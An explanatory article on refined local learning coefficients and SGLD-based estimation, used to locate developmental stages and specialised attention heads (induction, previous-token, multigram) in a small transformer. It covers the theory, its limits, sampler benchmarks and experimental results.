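# Refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities for locating changes during neural network training

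## What does it mean to detect a change during training?

Researchers use two families of measurements, refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities, to find out which part of a neural network changed during training and which part of the training data the change relates to. Both come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe built for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are an extreme case.

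A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the training data. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

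A network can reorganise internally while its loss keeps falling at about the same pace, so the loss curve can show very little of the change. A transition is a stretch of training in which the internal structure changes markedly, whether or not the loss shows it. One way to detect a transition is to decide beforehand which structure to expect and build a score for it. Another is to compute a general-purpose quantity at every checkpoint and look for the places where its curve turns. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second approach with a quantity called the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the refined measurements grew out of that work.

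### Transformers and how to intervene on them

The networks studied here are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. It adds a second vector, the positional embedding, which encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position, an attention head computes how much attention to give to that position and each earlier one, and copies information from them in those proportions. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately, but attention-only transformers do not. All heads read from and write to one running vector per position, the residual stream, so a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer wrote.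 A component is any chosen subset of the weights, such as those of a single head.

A previous-token attention head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier in the text and "Durs" appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has stored at "ley" the information that "Durs" came before it. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit. A circuit is a set of components and the quantities they compute and pass on, as confirmed by interventions.

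Other heads seem to work more like stores of common phrases. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) calls such a phrase a multigram, meaning a frequent sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as an opening bracket and a later closing bracket. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens without gaps, and a bigram is an n-gram of two tokens.

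Looking at where an attention head attends describes the head, but finding out whether it matters for a prediction takes an experiment. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and see on which tokens the loss rises. Path patching is narrower. It changes a component's output only where one particular later component receives it, and leaves the rest of the network as it was. If predictions get worse, the later component was using that input.

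### The volume of weights that do equally well

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's theory to a single trained network. Take weights w* at which the loss L has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around them. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, so does the volume, and it follows the law

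V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m a positive integer called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the LLC. When m is 1, as in all the examples below, the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ.

Suppose the network has one weight, w, and the loss is w². The loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. When ε drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the width of the interval for w² shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02. The width for w⁴ shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2, because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum.

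If we add a weight that does not affect the loss, that weight can range over the full width of the ball at any tolerance. It therefore multiplies V(ε) by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged.

The last example has two weights, u and v, and the loss (u + v)². Both weights affect the loss, since moving either one alone raises it, but moving u up and v down by the same amount changes nothing. The low-loss region is a strip along the line u = −v, with a width proportional to √ε and a length limited only by the ball. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2, although there are two weights. Changing variables to s = u + v and t = u − v gives the same result, because the loss becomes s² and t is an unused weight. Lau and colleagues prove that any such smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged. This is desirable because a property of the network shouldn't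 depend on the variables used to describe it.

If the loss rises quadratically and independently with each of a model's d weights, each weight contributes 1/2 to the LLC, for a total of d/2. Neural networks have LLCs below d/2. The lower the LLC, the more ways there are to vary the weights without raising the loss much.

The LLC differs from sharpness, although the two are easy to confuse. The loss 100w² is a hundred times as steep as w², but its volume is 0.2ε^(1/2), which has the same exponent. The usual measures of curvature also miss differences in the LLC because they rely on second derivatives. A weight with loss w⁴ contributes 1/4 to the LLC and a weight that does nothing contributes 0, but the second derivative at the minimum is zero for both.

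### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

In a network with millions of weights nobody can compute V(ε) directly. Lau and colleagues estimate the exponent from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander a little way from the checkpoint:

estimated LLC = nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

The average E runs over the local posterior, a probability distribution over weights near w*. Its density is proportional to

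exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

so weights are likely if they have low loss and lie close to the checkpoint. Here n is the number of data points and β the inverse temperature. Their product nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. The localization strength γ sets how strongly it holds the weights to the checkpoint.

The toy cases show most easily why this gives an exponent, if we ignore the pull toward the checkpoint. For the loss w², the local posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. An unused weight does not affect the loss, so without the pull, which γ controls, it would drift without limit.

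To draw weights from the local posterior, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with a leash and added noise. One sampling run goes like this:

1. Set the weights w to the checkpoint w*.
2. Draw a small random batch of data, compute the loss of w on it, and record that loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch loss, which is the direction in which it rises fastest.
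4. Move the weights by (h/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβ · gradient], where h is the step size, and add to each weight a random Gaussian number with variance h.
5. Repeat from step 2, some hundreds or thousands of times.
6. Discard the losses from the early steps, when the sampler was still spreading out from w*. Average the rest, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

For the loss w², with w* = 0, nβ = 21.7, γ = 1 and h = 0.001, a run might begin with a random kick of 0.03, where the loss is 0.0009 and the gradient is 0.06. The next step pulls the weight back by about 0.0007 and adds another random kick, typically of around 0.03. At first the kicks outweigh the pull, so the weight tends to move away from the origin. The gradient grows with distance, and after about a hundred steps the pull balances the kicks. The weight is then typically about 0.15 from the origin, and the average loss is near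 0.023. Multiplying that loss by 21.7 gives 0.49, slightly below the true value of 1/2. Most of the gap comes from the γ term, which also pulls the weight toward w*.

For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 such chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, with batches of 100 text samples and nβ set to 100/log 100, or about 21.7. All checkpoints together took around 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They reused the same batches and random noise at each checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother.

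Lau and colleagues tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. The estimates closely matched the exact values Miki Aoyagi had derived for such networks, in tests with up to 100 million weights. For transformers there are no exact values to compare with, and most checkpoints are not minima of the loss, so the order and shape of the estimates are more reliable than their size.

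### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They chose this architecture because Olsson and colleagues had already studied induction heads in such networks. They estimated the LLC across training, smoothed the curve, and took its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the slope was zero or close to it.

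Bayesian statistics gives a reason to treat plateaus as boundaries. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner gives more weight to a region around a minimum when n · L + λ · log n is smaller, where n is the number of data points, L is the loss and λ is the learning coefficient. With few data, a region with a low coefficient can receive more weight despite a worse loss. As n grows, the loss term dominates, and the learner may jump to a region with lower loss and a higher coefficient.

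*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example of this trade in a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the inputs as the corners of a pentagon, with a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a lower loss of 0.04819 but a higher LLC of 8.5. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three parameters that had been free, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC.

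Training a transformer by gradient descent is a different process from feeding more and more data to a Bayesian learner. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy, and the real test of their boundaries is whether anything recognisable happens between them. They found four boundaries and therefore five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What the network acquires |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigram statistics: which token tends to follow which |
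| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Use of token positions; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | The beginnings of previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and with them better prediction late in a text |
| LM5 | 17,000 onward | Nothing that the researchers' scores picked up |

A separate measurement supports each entry. For LM1, the researchers counted token pairs in the training text and compared the counts with the network's predictions. The match was best around the end of the stage, when the cross-entropy was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. For LM2, they ablated the positional embedding, which barely changed the loss before step 900 but clearly increased it afterwards. For LM3 and LM4, they built random token sequences and measured where each head attended. Attention to the previous token rose over both stages in two first-layer heads,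 and during LM4 two second-layer heads began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. Over the same steps, the loss at the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss at the 50th, as expected if the network had started to use repetition.

Some of the preparation for the induction circuit doesn't show up in either outputs or attention. In LM2, the heads that would later form the circuit had already begun to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream.

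The stages replicate reasonably well. In five training runs with different random seeds, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time. LM5 split further in three of the runs, at a point in training where the estimates are noisy. The exact boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling a slope flat. The loss curve could not have replaced the LLC, because the language model's boundaries do not stand out in it. Results from a second network, which the researchers trained on linear regression problems, suggest that curvature could not have replaced it either. The LLC also divided that network's training into five stages, but statistics of the second derivatives missed three of the four boundaries.

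The LLC fell during LM3, while the first half of the induction circuit was forming, so a higher coefficient does not simply mean more ability. The Bayesian account of jumps to higher coefficients does not explain this decrease. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they have no firm explanation. They also say that they have shown the coefficient and the structure changing at the same time, but have not established a causal link between them.

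Others have since adopted the practice. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the LLC as its main tool for following small transformers as they learn to sort. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) applied it to grokking in networks that learn addition modulo a prime. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly succeeds. They interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a general one with a lower LLC, and report that the LLC, estimated from the training data, tracks the onset of generalisation. The LLC is attractive here because the training loss is close to zero both before and after the change.

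*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of local volume that needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD chains take a long time to settle. Evidence that doesn't use the LLC also gives some support to the early part of the sequence that Hoogland and colleagues saw. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers trained on synthetic data also begin with the statistics of two and three neighbouring tokens, when only their first layers are active.

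*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes the estimated LLC as jumping when a new piece of internal structure forms. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier been more careful, calling their two networks case studies and not claiming that other transformers would develop in the same way.

### What one number leaves open

Suppose that u is a weight in one attention head and v a weight in another, and that the loss near the checkpoint is u² + v⁴. The two terms' contributions add up to an LLC of 3/4. If training later turns the loss into u⁴ + v², the heads' contributions swap but the LLC is still 3/4, so a curve of the whole network's LLC would not show the change. If training instead turns the loss into u² + v², the LLC rises to 1. It would also rise from 3/4 to 1 if the loss had started as u⁴ + v² and the u term had changed to u², so the total alone can't show which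 head changed.

The same difficulty arises with the data. The loss is an average over the whole training set, which for the Pile includes prose, computer code and much else. Starting to match brackets and starting to track surnames may therefore produce the same bend in a network's loss curve.

The LLC curve showed Hoogland and colleagues when to look, and they linked LM4 to induction heads using scores that earlier researchers had designed for induction heads. This was a sensible check on a new method, and it worked because the structure was already familiar. A structure that nobody has described before has no ready-made score, and that is where a detector would be most useful.

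So the problem of locating a change divides into three questions.

**Which component changed?** An answer identifies the head, layer or other subset of weights that the loss now constrains differently.

**Which data did it change in response to?** The answer would be the kind of text, or even the particular tokens in context, that the new structure serves. Wang and colleagues aimed to answer both this question and the one about components, and developed versions of the LLC for each.

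**Which computation does the component now carry out?** The other two answers don't settle this. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can do equally well on the same training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and that they will then behave differently on new inputs. The memorising and generalising solutions in grokking are an example. The size of a coefficient doesn't identify the function either. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that can implement either the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, or a random lookup table. The identity function has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table an LLC of 1/16, so the function with the longer description has the lower coefficient. They acknowledge that the example is contrived and suspect that real networks are better behaved.

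## How is the learning coefficient restricted to one component or one kind of data?

The LLC depends on which weights may vary and which data the loss averages over. The ordinary LLC lets every weight vary and uses the training data. Wang and colleagues obtained their refined coefficients by restricting which weights may vary, changing the data, or both.

### Freezing weights and swapping data

To single out a component, they split the space of weights W into a product U × V. V holds the component's own weights and U holds all the others, so a checkpoint w* splits into a pair (u*, v*). To single out a kind of data, they replace the training distribution q with another distribution q′, such as computer code. Write L′ for the loss on q′. Since V now stands for the component, let vol(ε) denote the volume of those v near v* for which L′(u*, v) exceeds L′(u*, v*) by less than ε. The weights in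 U stay at u* throughout. The refined coefficient is

λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

This formula gives the same exponent as before. If vol(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), and −log₂ of that factor is λ. So λ is also the number of extra bits we need to specify the component's weights each time we halve the tolerance ε. A direction with loss v² adds half a bit per halving, and a direction with loss v⁴ adds a quarter of a bit.

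The two choices give four coefficients:

| | Loss on the training data | Loss on q′ |
|---|---|---|
| All weights move | LLC | data-refined LLC |
| Only V moves | weight-refined LLC | doubly refined LLC |

The estimator needs few changes. The sampler draws its batches from q′, and it uses them both for the gradient and for the losses it records. It computes each update as before, noise included, but then projects it onto V, which just means setting the update to zero for every weight outside the component. The samples therefore follow the density

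exp(−nβ · L′(u*, v) − (γ/2) · ‖v − v*‖²)

and the estimate is nβ · (E[L′(u*, v)] − L′(u*, v*)). Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps with nβ = 30, γ = 200 and a step size of 0.001, and kept all the steps.

Because the gradient also comes from q′, changing the data changes which weights the sampler visits. A comparison between code and prose therefore measures each loss on a different set of sampled weights.

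Wang and colleagues also used a one-layer transformer as the substitute for the training data. They replaced the actual next token with the small model's whole distribution over next tokens, and defined the loss as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that distribution to the larger network's. The KL divergence from p to r is the average of log(p/r) under p, which is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A one-layer transformer can predict only fairly simple patterns, so the learning coefficient for this loss measures how tightly those patterns constrain the larger network's weights.

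### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

The weight-refined LLC of a head is its share of the network's LLC when the loss is a sum of separate terms, as in the earlier example u² + v⁴, but not when one component can compensate for another.

The LLCs of a model's components need not add up to the LLC of the whole model. For example, a model with two weights, x and y, might have the residual (the difference between its output and the correct answer) y + x², and so the loss (y + x²)². If both weights can move, we can replace y with the variable s = y + x². The loss becomes s², which doesn't depend on x, so the LLC is 1/2. If y is frozen at 0, the loss is x⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. If x is frozen at 0 instead, the loss is y² and the LLC is 1/2. The two components' LLCs add up to 3/4, while the whole model's is 1/2.

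The discrepancy comes from the curve y = −x². The weights can move together along it without increasing the loss, because a change in y offsets each change in x. Freezing one weight prevents this. Weight refinement therefore misses every combined movement of the component and the rest of the network. A transformer may have many of these, since a later head can adapt to a change in an earlier head's output.

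A component's coefficient also depends on the values of the frozen weights. All points on the curve y = −x² give the same output and the same full LLC. At the origin, x alone has a coefficient of 1/4. At the point x = 1, y = −1, freezing y makes the loss (x² − 1)², which is about 4(x − 1)² near x = 1, so the coefficient of x is 1/2. A network could move along the curve from the first point to the second without changing its predictions, and the weight-refined LLC of x would double. A change in a component's weight-refined LLC during training therefore doesn't prove that the component has started to do something new.

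The weight-refined LLC also depends on how the weights are split. Unlike the full LLC, it is guaranteed to stay the same only under changes of variables within V. If the same model were described with the weights s and x, freezing s would leave x with no effect and a coefficient of 0. For attention heads, the architecture supplies the split, so it isn't arbitrary, but the coefficients still depend on it.

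Data-refined coefficients don't necessarily add up to the coefficient for the combined data either. Suppose the loss on prose is x² and the loss on code is also x². Each has an LLC of 1/2, and so does any mixture of the two. If the loss on code is y² instead, each kind of data still has an LLC of 1/2, but a mixture has an LLC of 1. The two separate coefficients are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether prose and code rely on the same weights. The main reason to use data and weight refinement together is that they can help distinguish such cases. With the loss on code, the coefficient of x is 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

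### When two datasets must have the same coefficient

For a natural choice of loss, changing only the proportions of the contexts in a dataset can't change the exact learning coefficient. For example, a dataset of 90% prose and 10% code has the same exact coefficient as one that contains the same contexts in the reverse proportions.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measure loss as the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the altered weights. The learning coefficient then reflects how far the weights can move before the network's predictions change. The checkpoint is a minimum of this loss by construction, because the divergence of its predictions from themselves is zero.

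Let k(c, w) be this divergence for a context c, and let K(w) and K′(w) be its averages over q and q′. Suppose there are positive constants a and b such that

a · q(c) ≤ q′(c) ≤ b · q(c) for every context c

None of the k(c, w) are negative, so the same bounds carry over to the averages:

a · K(w) ≤ K′(w) ≤ b · K(w)

Any weights with K below ε/b therefore have K′ below ε, and any weights with K′ below ε have K below ε/a. So the volume for q′ at tolerance ε lies between the volumes for q at ε/b and at ε/a. If the volume for q is c₀ε^λ, for some constant c₀, these bounds are c₀b^(−λ)ε^λ and c₀a^(−λ)ε^λ. Both have the exponent λ, so the volume for q′ does too. The same argument holds when only the weights in V vary. Ji and colleagues similarly bound the divergence above and below by multiples of the squared change in the network's log-odds, to show that the divergence and the squared change have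 the same local geometry.

In the example, a is 1/9 and b is 9. If prose constrains only x and code constrains only y, the two mixtures have losses like 0.9x² + 0.1y² and 0.1x² + 0.9y². Both mixtures have an exact LLC of 1, and the LLC restricted to x is 1/2 in both.

The bound fails when one dataset leaves out contexts that the other contains. If q′ is pure prose, no positive a works, and the LLC falls from 1 to 1/2 because the data no longer constrain y. The upper bound still holds in this case, so moving to a slice of the original data can't raise the exact coefficient. If q′ contains contexts that q lacks, b does not exist and the coefficient can rise. The argument also doesn't cover a change in the targets, such as replacing the checkpoint's own predictions with a one-layer model's. Even when the bound holds, it may be useless in practice. If some contexts are a million times rarer in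 one dataset than in the other, the shared exponent may appear only at tolerances far below those a sampler explores.

Wang and colleagues predicted that an induction head would have a higher coefficient on code than on the training data, because repeated patterns are frequent in code. But the Pile contains code, and if their code dataset were a slice of it, the exact coefficient for preserving predictions could not be higher there. Their loss uses the actual next tokens, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly. Still, an argument from frequency concerns how steeply the loss rises, which affects the estimates because they are made at a finite temperature.

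### What the sampler's settings do to the number

The exact LLC describes a limit in which the tolerance shrinks to zero, whereas an estimate uses fixed values of nβ and γ. Take a single weight u with loss ½u², and set nβ = γ = 100. The local posterior is then proportional to exp(−50u² − 50u²), a bell curve with variance 1/200. The average loss is half the variance, or 0.0025, and multiplying it by nβ gives an estimate of 0.25. The true coefficient is 0.5. The estimate is half that because the pull toward the checkpoint, set by γ, constrains the weight as strongly as the loss does.

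For a direction of curvature h, the general result is

estimate = ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

Directions much steeper than γ/(nβ) count almost in full, and much flatter ones hardly count. In practice, the estimate is therefore a soft count of steep directions, where the threshold for steepness depends on the settings.

Two datasets with equal exact coefficients can therefore give different estimates. For example, suppose the prose and code mixtures instead have a loss of ½x² on prose and ½y² on code. With 90% prose, the curvature along x is 0.9 and the estimate for x alone is 0.24, while with 10% prose the curvature is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05. The exact coefficient is 0.5 in both cases. Raising nβ to 10,000 while leaving γ at 100 brings the estimates to 0.49 and 0.45, so the gap comes mostly from the temperature.

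Such a gap can be informative. If prose constrains a head's weights more strongly than code does, that helps us find out what the head responds to, and the exact coefficient would not show this difference. But the estimate then measures the strength of constraint at one chosen scale, so a comparison is fair only if nβ and γ stay the same. On several datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the whole network's LLC fell during stage LM3 between about step 5,500 and step 8,000, slightly earlier than Hoogland and colleagues had found. They thought a small increase in nβ was a more likely cause of the shift than the datasets themselves.

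There may be no natural value for nβ. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that the curvatures within a component form a continuous range without a gap between steep and flat directions. Raising nβ brings in more directions, so the part of the estimate that comes from curvature keeps growing.

A second problem arises if the checkpoint isn't at a minimum. Keep nβ = γ = 100 and leave the checkpoint at u = 0, but let the loss be ½(u − 0.1)², which is lowest at u = 0.1. The pull toward the checkpoint and the pull toward the minimum are equally strong, so the samples centre on 0.05, again with variance 1/200. Their average loss is

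½ · (0.005 + 0.05²) = 0.00375

The loss at the checkpoint is 0.005. The samples have a lower average loss of 0.00375, so the estimate is 100 · (0.00375 − 0.005) = −0.125. A true LLC can't be negative, since a volume can't grow as its tolerance shrinks. The spread of the samples contributes +0.25 to the estimate, as before, and their drift downhill contributes −0.375. A stronger pull toward the checkpoint shrinks both contributions toward zero. With γ = 1,000 the estimate rises to about −0.04, but it is no more meaningful.

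Data refinement can cause this problem because training lowers the loss on q, and the loss on q′ need not be lowest at the same weights. A network trained on mixed text could usually improve on code by getting worse at prose, and the sampler will move in that direction. A low estimate on a new dataset can therefore mean either that the data constrains the component loosely or that the component could still improve on that data. Weight refinement does not add to the problem, because if the full loss has a minimum at w*, it still has one there when only V can vary.

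Ji and colleagues remove this drift by measuring the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. The coefficient then measures how tightly the weights must be held in place to preserve the network's current predictions, including its mistakes. That seems acceptable for locating a change in behaviour, but the result is a different quantity from the one Wang and colleagues estimated.

### Can the ordering be trusted?

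Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to check whether a checkpoint is a minimum, and no true coefficients to compare their estimates with. They therefore trust only the order of the estimates. If one head has a higher estimate than another, they have reason to believe its true coefficient is also higher.

The formula for quadratic directions shows that the estimates can rank two components in the wrong order. Suppose one component has a single direction of curvature 1 and another has two directions of curvature 0.1. The true coefficients are 0.5 and 1, but with nβ = γ = 100 the estimates are 0.25 and 0.09. Whether this happens in real networks depends on how their curvatures are distributed, which has to be determined by experiment.

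Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a benchmark that tests both the values and the order of coefficient estimates. Like Lau and colleagues, they used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix per layer. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest coefficient that any optimal weights can have, which is only a lower bound for the weights they had generated. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed weights whose coefficients they could calculate exactly.

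Two methods produce weight matrices whose learning coefficient can be calculated. The first, which gives "special parameters", starts with matrices that are zero except for ones in the first few places on the diagonal. It then multiplies them by random invertible matrices, chosen so that those between neighbouring layers cancel. This hides the simple pattern but leaves the coefficient unchanged. Special parameters are the most degenerate optimal weights, meaning those that leave the most freedom to move, and Aoyagi's formula gives their coefficient. The second method gives "generic parameters", for which the number of ones differs from layer to layer, and finding the coefficient requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. This is feasible only for networks of up to about 10,000 weights, whereas special parameters are used for networks of up to about 100 million.

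Each sampling run took 50,000 steps and averaged over only the last 5,000. The dataset had n = 1,000,000 points, γ was 1, and β was 1/log n, so nβ was about 72,000. Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased under this scaling of β as n goes to infinity.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every weight. RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step size by the square root of the average, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. AdamSGLD does the same and also smooths the gradient over recent steps. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the weights momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

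Every sampler got the coefficients of the special parameters right on average at some step size, but with a real network nobody knows which step size that is. In networks of about 10 million weights, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Many plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at the step sizes that gave an average error near zero. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD also did best at 100 million weights, though by a smaller margin. The results at 100,000 weights were less clear.

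Another practical advantage of RMSPropSGLD is that its failures are easy to detect. When the step size is too large, the losses spike and the estimates climb to many times d/2, the theoretical maximum for a network with d weights, so a user can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct value. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without these clear signs.

The estimation errors depend on the kind of weights. On small networks, plain SGLD was accurate for generic parameters but consistently too low for special ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were systematically too high for generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall at this size. If transformers produce similar biases, then when a component moves from less degenerate to more degenerate weights during training, its estimated coefficient will drop further than the true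 one, and part of the bend in the curve will come from the sampler.

The benchmark gives Wang and colleagues some support on the question of order. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates correctly ranked two networks, across all pairs in a size class. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ranked pairs well over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also ranked pairs well at step sizes too small for accurate values, so the order can be right even when the values are wrong. However, the networks in a class differ greatly. Those in the 10-million class have 2 to 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, so many pairs should have very different true coefficients. Two heads in one transformer are the same size and may have similar coefficients, which would make them harder to rank.

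The experiments on linear networks tested the coefficient of all weights together. To test it on single components, Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the weight-refined LLC of individual heads in a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on the Pile, at checkpoints throughout training. They tried step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. For the head whose results they show, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves across step sizes and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. Wang and colleagues had used plain SGLD with a step size within the range tested here. The true values for this transformer are unknown, so the test shows which sampler is more stable but not whether its estimates are biased.

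Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly as the weights get larger. A loss of x⁴ breaks this assumption. With nβ = 100 and a step size of 0.001, and ignoring the noise and the pull toward the checkpoint, each step subtracts 0.2x³ from x. From x = 4 the sampler jumps to −8.8, then to about 127, and diverges. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the usual guarantees don't apply to any such network with more than one layer. In practice the samplers often work anyway, apparently because they stay close to where they started, but nobody has explained what determines the region they explore. That region can be large in Pythia-1B, where Ji and colleagues report that SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions.

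Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the codimension of the set of optimal weights, where the codimension is the dimension of the whole weight space minus the dimension of that set. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on the LLC. For example, the loss x⁴, which we got above by freezing y, has a single optimal point on a line, so half the codimension is 1/2, but its learning coefficient is 1/4. Freezing part of a network can produce cases like this, and the benchmark contains none.

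The benchmark and the transformer estimates also use different settings. A direction contributes half its true value when its curvature is γ/(nβ). In the benchmark that threshold is about 0.00001, so practically every constrained direction counts in full. With the settings Wang and colleagues used for their transformer, the threshold is 6.7, and a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.07 instead of the exact 0.5. The thresholds are not directly comparable, because the two losses are on different scales. Some directions in the transformer also have curvatures of up to about 5,000 during training, and these count almost in full at either setting. For flatter directions, success on the benchmark is weak evidence that the transformer estimates are close to the exact coefficient.

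## What did refined coefficients show about attention heads in a small language model?

Nobody knows the true learning coefficients of a transformer's attention heads, so the best available test of the refined estimates is whether they agree with what other methods find in the same network. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in the study that introduced the refined coefficients, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used the same two-layer attention-only transformer and training run as Hoogland and colleagues, so the stages LM1 to LM5 apply unchanged.

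The network has eight heads in each layer, has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, with a checkpoint every 10 steps. Each head has about 33,000 weights, so an estimate for one head freezes 99% of the network's 3.4 million weights, most of which belong to the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. At the settings given earlier, one estimate takes 800 gradient steps, so covering all sixteen heads takes 12,800 steps per checkpoint.

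Each head is named by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. So 0:7 is the last head in the first layer, and 1:0 is the first head in the second.

### Sorting the heads by other means

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads without using the coefficients, so that they could compare the coefficients with the result. For each head, they replaced its output with its average and searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. A program then checked each prediction against four templates in order: whether the token continued a repeated sequence, closed a bracket, completed a common phrase with a gap, or completed one without a gap. They classified the head by the template that fitted the most predictions, even if it fitted well under half of them. For the previous-token and induction heads, they started from the attention scores that Olsson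 and colleagues had designed.

| Type | Heads | Role at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Help to close brackets, quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor" |
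| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Help to complete phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce" or "prevent … from" |

Some of these labels fit better than others. Of the predictions that depended most on head 1:5, 98% closed a bracket in this wide sense, compared with 43.2% for 1:3 and 23.4% for 0:7. Wang and colleagues checked the remaining predictions for 0:7 by hand and found many bracket-like cases that the program had missed.

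The multigram class is also very broad, since it includes every head that isn't a previous-token, current-token or induction head. The last template is easy to satisfy because it accepts any leftover prediction if the text from the most-attended token up to the predicted one occurs at least twice. So when the coefficients agree with these types, they agree with three narrow classes and a catch-all.

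### Curves that separate during training

The attention heads' weight-refined curves start out similar and diverge during training. By the end, heads of the same type tend to have curves that are similar in height and shape and change direction at similar training steps.

Wang and colleagues checked this impression with K-means, a clustering algorithm that treats each curve as a point with one coordinate per checkpoint. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each curve to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its curves, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers clustered each layer separately. They first joined each head's curve on the training data to its curve on GitHub code, so the clusters reflect both data and weight refinement.

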